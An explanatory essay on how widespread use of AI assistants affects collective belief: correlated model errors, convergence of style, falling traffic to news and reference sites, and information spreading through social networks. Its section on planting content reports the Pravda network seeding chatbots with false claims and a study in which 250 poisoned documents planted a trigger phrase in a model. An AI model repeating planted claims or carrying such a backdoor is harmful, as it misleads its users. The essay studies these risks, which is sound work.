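One experiment did ask people to value a change for everyone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They told students that some offers could be carried out for real money, to make the choices realistic.

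| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers have asked the others to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would have had to be paid $55 to quit alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. The $79 difference is an estimate of how much worse it is to be the only student without TikTok than to live on a campus where nobody has it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the result, because students put a clearly positive value on everyone having map apps.

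The trap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. In addition, 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Instagram users' answers were more consistent, with 46% willing to pay for everyone to leave and 57% preferring a world without Instagram.

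Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that early adopters typically benefit, because they join before there is much pressure to. A survey of early users would therefore miss a trap that later users fall into. A student might feel she has to use an assistant because her classmates do, even though assistants don't connect people to their friends. Researchers could test for this with the same three questions, but those measure what people want. Finding out how mass use affects people's beliefs requires studying groups.

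### A crowd that follows one assistant

Take 101 people who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98.

Now suppose they all follow one assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

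The majority gets worse long before everyone has joined:

| People who follow the assistant | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

When the assistant is wrong, its 30 followers all vote for the same wrong answer, and the other 71 people rarely outvote them. A trial comparing users with non-users would show a gain of 20 points in every row that includes both groups.

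The majority is right more often when people use several assistants. Suppose the 101 people divide evenly among assistants that are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is then right 90% of the time with three assistants, 94% with five, and 98% with nine, which matches the original crowd. But if more than half of the people use the same assistant, its answer wins every vote, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many other assistants there are.

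Real assistants are only partly independent. Suppose that they all give the same answer on half of the questions and make independent errors on the other half, and that each assistant is right 80% of the time on both halves. The majority answer of three assistants is then right about 85% of the time, and adding more assistants can't raise that above 90%.

But optimists point out that many people already deferred to someone else before they had assistants. Suppose everyone used to take their answers to 47% of questions from the same television news, which was right 60% of the time. The majority would then have been right only about 80% of the time before the switch to the assistant. Switching would improve each person's accuracy and leave the majority's unchanged. If people had relied on television for more of their answers, the assistant would improve both. Shared errors therefore support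 the pessimists' case only where people's mistakes used to be fairly independent.

An assistant can also make a group's errors more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical novices diagnose lung cancer from scans, some of them with an AI that estimated the probability of cancer. Novices who had no AI at any stage were right 67.8% of the time, and simulated three-person committees of them 70.5%. Those who used the AI only while diagnosing were right 75.5% of the time, and their committees 82.6%. They departed from the AI's advice in 67% of the cases where it was wrong and 23% of those where it was right. But they had a specialised tool, some training and a strong incentive to be accurate, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about tariffs may have no way to notice a mistake.

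Researchers could test which case everyday use resembles by randomly giving some groups a single assistant, others a mixture of assistants, and the rest none. They would have to score each group's majority answer as well as its members' individual answers, which trials of individuals don't do.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

Models from different companies make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second opinion from another good model is less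 likely to catch the ones that remain.

More recent models show the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the market in June 2026, including those of the leading companies. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as predicted from the similarity between pairs of models. In a smaller set of 15 models, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers, so switching to another company's model helps only slightly.

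*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of this similarity may be an artefact of errors in the answer key, which make every good model look wrong in the same way. We can also learn little from exam questions about disputed claims in the news.

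Forecasts of real events are closer to politics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, their errors correlated at 0.77. That number overstates their similarity. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models are unusually similar.

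Spiro also looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. He found no detectable effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. It used the first forecasts recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

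Similar errors make it harder to check an assistant by asking others. Three independent assistants that are each right 80% of the time are right 98% of the time when they all agree, according to a formula in Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If they always give the same answer as each other on half of the questions, as in the example above, they are right only 86% of the time when they agree, so a user who thinks they are independent will be too confident.

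### Do people who use assistants become more alike?

Models also give similar replies when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 models gave strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the test to 13 languages and found that replies from different models varied more than repeated replies from one model, but less than replies from different people.

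The evidence for an "artificial hivemind" is weaker than the name implies. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original work's similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is probably real. But changing the instructions reliably produced more varied replies.

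People who write with a model can also become more alike without noticing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Each author sees only that her own story has improved because, as *The convergence paradox* explains, variety is a property of a set of texts and not of any one writer.

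Wording seems to converge more than ideas do. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that people submitted to Kaggle competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. The code's literal wording became more alike, but he found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems did. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and likewise found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. In art, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that people who used image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't.

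Data on actual conversations are mixed. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who found that the diversity of people's conversations with GPT models fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but rose in other periods. None of these studies measured whether people came to believe the same things. They give little support to Matthews's view of assistants as a converging medium, or to the fear that everyone will think alike.

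### What happens to the sources

Assistants depend on pages that people write, and a good answer removes much of the reason to visit them. In March 2025 Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link in the summary in 1%. When Google didn't show a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, so the summary may not explain the whole difference.

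Reference sites have lost visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed both AI answers and young people's use of social video. It warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors. News publishers seem to have lost more. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported in January 2026, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, that traffic from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The American presidential election in November 2024 probably exaggerates the fall.

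The best evidence that an assistant can shrink its own supply of information comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Programmers may not have lost much, since they could get answers from ChatGPT, and developers can train later models on the results of running code. An assistant can't get news of last night's council meeting this way, because someone has to attend and report it.

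This mechanism supports the pessimists' view, and it could do harm even if every answer were accurate. A person who switches from a local newspaper to an assistant may be better informed this year, but the newspaper's lost income could leave everyone less informed later. AI companies can offset some of the loss by paying for material. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, but a small newspaper has much less bargaining power than News Corp. Because a fall in visits doesn't show how much reporting has been lost, researchers estimating the harm need to count reporters and original stories as well as clicks.

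Google brought its AI summaries to American users in May 2024 but to Germany, Italy and Spain only in March 2025, so researchers could compare how news sites' traffic, staff and output changed in each country after the summaries arrived. The ten months between the launches are long enough to detect lost traffic, but probably too short to show whether newspapers close as a result.

### Planting content for models to repeat

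As people rely more on assistants, writing pages for models instead of readers becomes more worthwhile. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human visitors, had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

In an August 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less when they asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation. About 5% of the replies repeated false claims, and 8% cited the Pravda network. Those citations mostly appeared when the question was about an obscure claim that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The two teams asked different questions, so both figures may be right.

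Planted material can also enter a model's training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden flaw, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. But the flaw only made the model produce gibberish when its prompt contained a particular phrase. It may be harder to make a model repeat a believable lie that thousands of other documents contradict.

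Planted claims support the pessimists' case most strongly on local and breaking stories, where little reliable reporting exists. If newspapers closed, more stories would lack such reporting. The optimists can point out that a company that discovers a planted claim can correct it for all its users at once, whereas a false rumour on Facebook has to be corrected post by post. To measure how easily claims can be planted, researchers could publish harmless invented facts on new websites, check every month which assistants repeat them, and then take the pages down. They would still need a survey to find out whether anyone believed the answers.

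### From one user to the next

An assistant can also affect people through what its users tell their friends. Proma, Pate and colleagues studied this in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement, saw three responses to it, and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a bot that the researchers had given the correct answer and told to tailor its argument to the reader. Participants then chose three sources to follow, and repeated the process for three rounds.

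People who saw the bot's response moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. About 70% followed the bot at least once. They also seemed to choose more accurate people to follow. The people they followed averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (the truth) to 4 (as far from it as possible), compared with 2.02 in the control group.

The second comparison probably exaggerates the bot's influence on whom people followed. To keep the bot from distorting the average, the researchers left out each participant's most accurate source. For someone who followed the bot, this removed the bot and kept both humans. In the control group, it removed the best of three humans and kept the other two. If ratings were spread evenly and everyone chose humans at random, this rule alone would make the control group's choices look 0.6 points worse than those of people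 who followed the bot, more than the reported difference.

The first result is sounder, and it supports the optimists as long as the assistant is accurate. But the experiment showed the bot's message to everyone in the treatment group. On a real network, people see such a message only if they ask an assistant or come across someone else's exchange with it.

They can do both with Grok on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, May 2026) analysed 169,137 public exchanges from the first three months after X let users summon Grok into conversations in March 2025. About 80% of requests were replies in existing threads, and 38% of exchanges touched on politics. Users most often asked for information (37% of requests) or a fact-check (18%).

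Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts, and 77% of the people who asked it something did so only once. This supports the forecast of little change, but the median doesn't measure total exposure, because a few answers under popular posts can have more readers than thousands of ordinary ones combined. The data also come from Grok's first months on X, when many people were probably just trying it out, so they have the same weakness as early studies of Twitter.

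Grok was much faster than X's other way of correcting posts, Community Notes, which appear once users who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. For 86% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok first. But Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only slightly more than half the time.

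To measure how far an assistant's influence spreads, researchers would have to randomize whole communities. They could offer free access to nobody in some towns, to a quarter of adults in others and to three-quarters in the rest, then compare people who got no offer across the three groups of towns. Any difference between them would be an effect on non-users. This is expensive because neighbours resemble one another, so each extra person surveyed in a town adds less information. If beliefs within a town correlate at just 0.02, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two equal sets of towns would take about 75 towns in total, with 250 people surveyed in each. That is roughly six times as many people as a trial that randomizes individuals would need.

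A staggered launch can provide a similar comparison more cheaply. Facebook opened at one college after another starting in 2004, and Luca Braghieri and colleagues later used the order of those launches to show that Facebook had worsened students' mental health. They could do this because colleges had already been surveying students about their health. To learn how assistants affect a whole society's beliefs, researchers need surveys of factual knowledge in places where few people use assistants yet, but half of American adults already use them.
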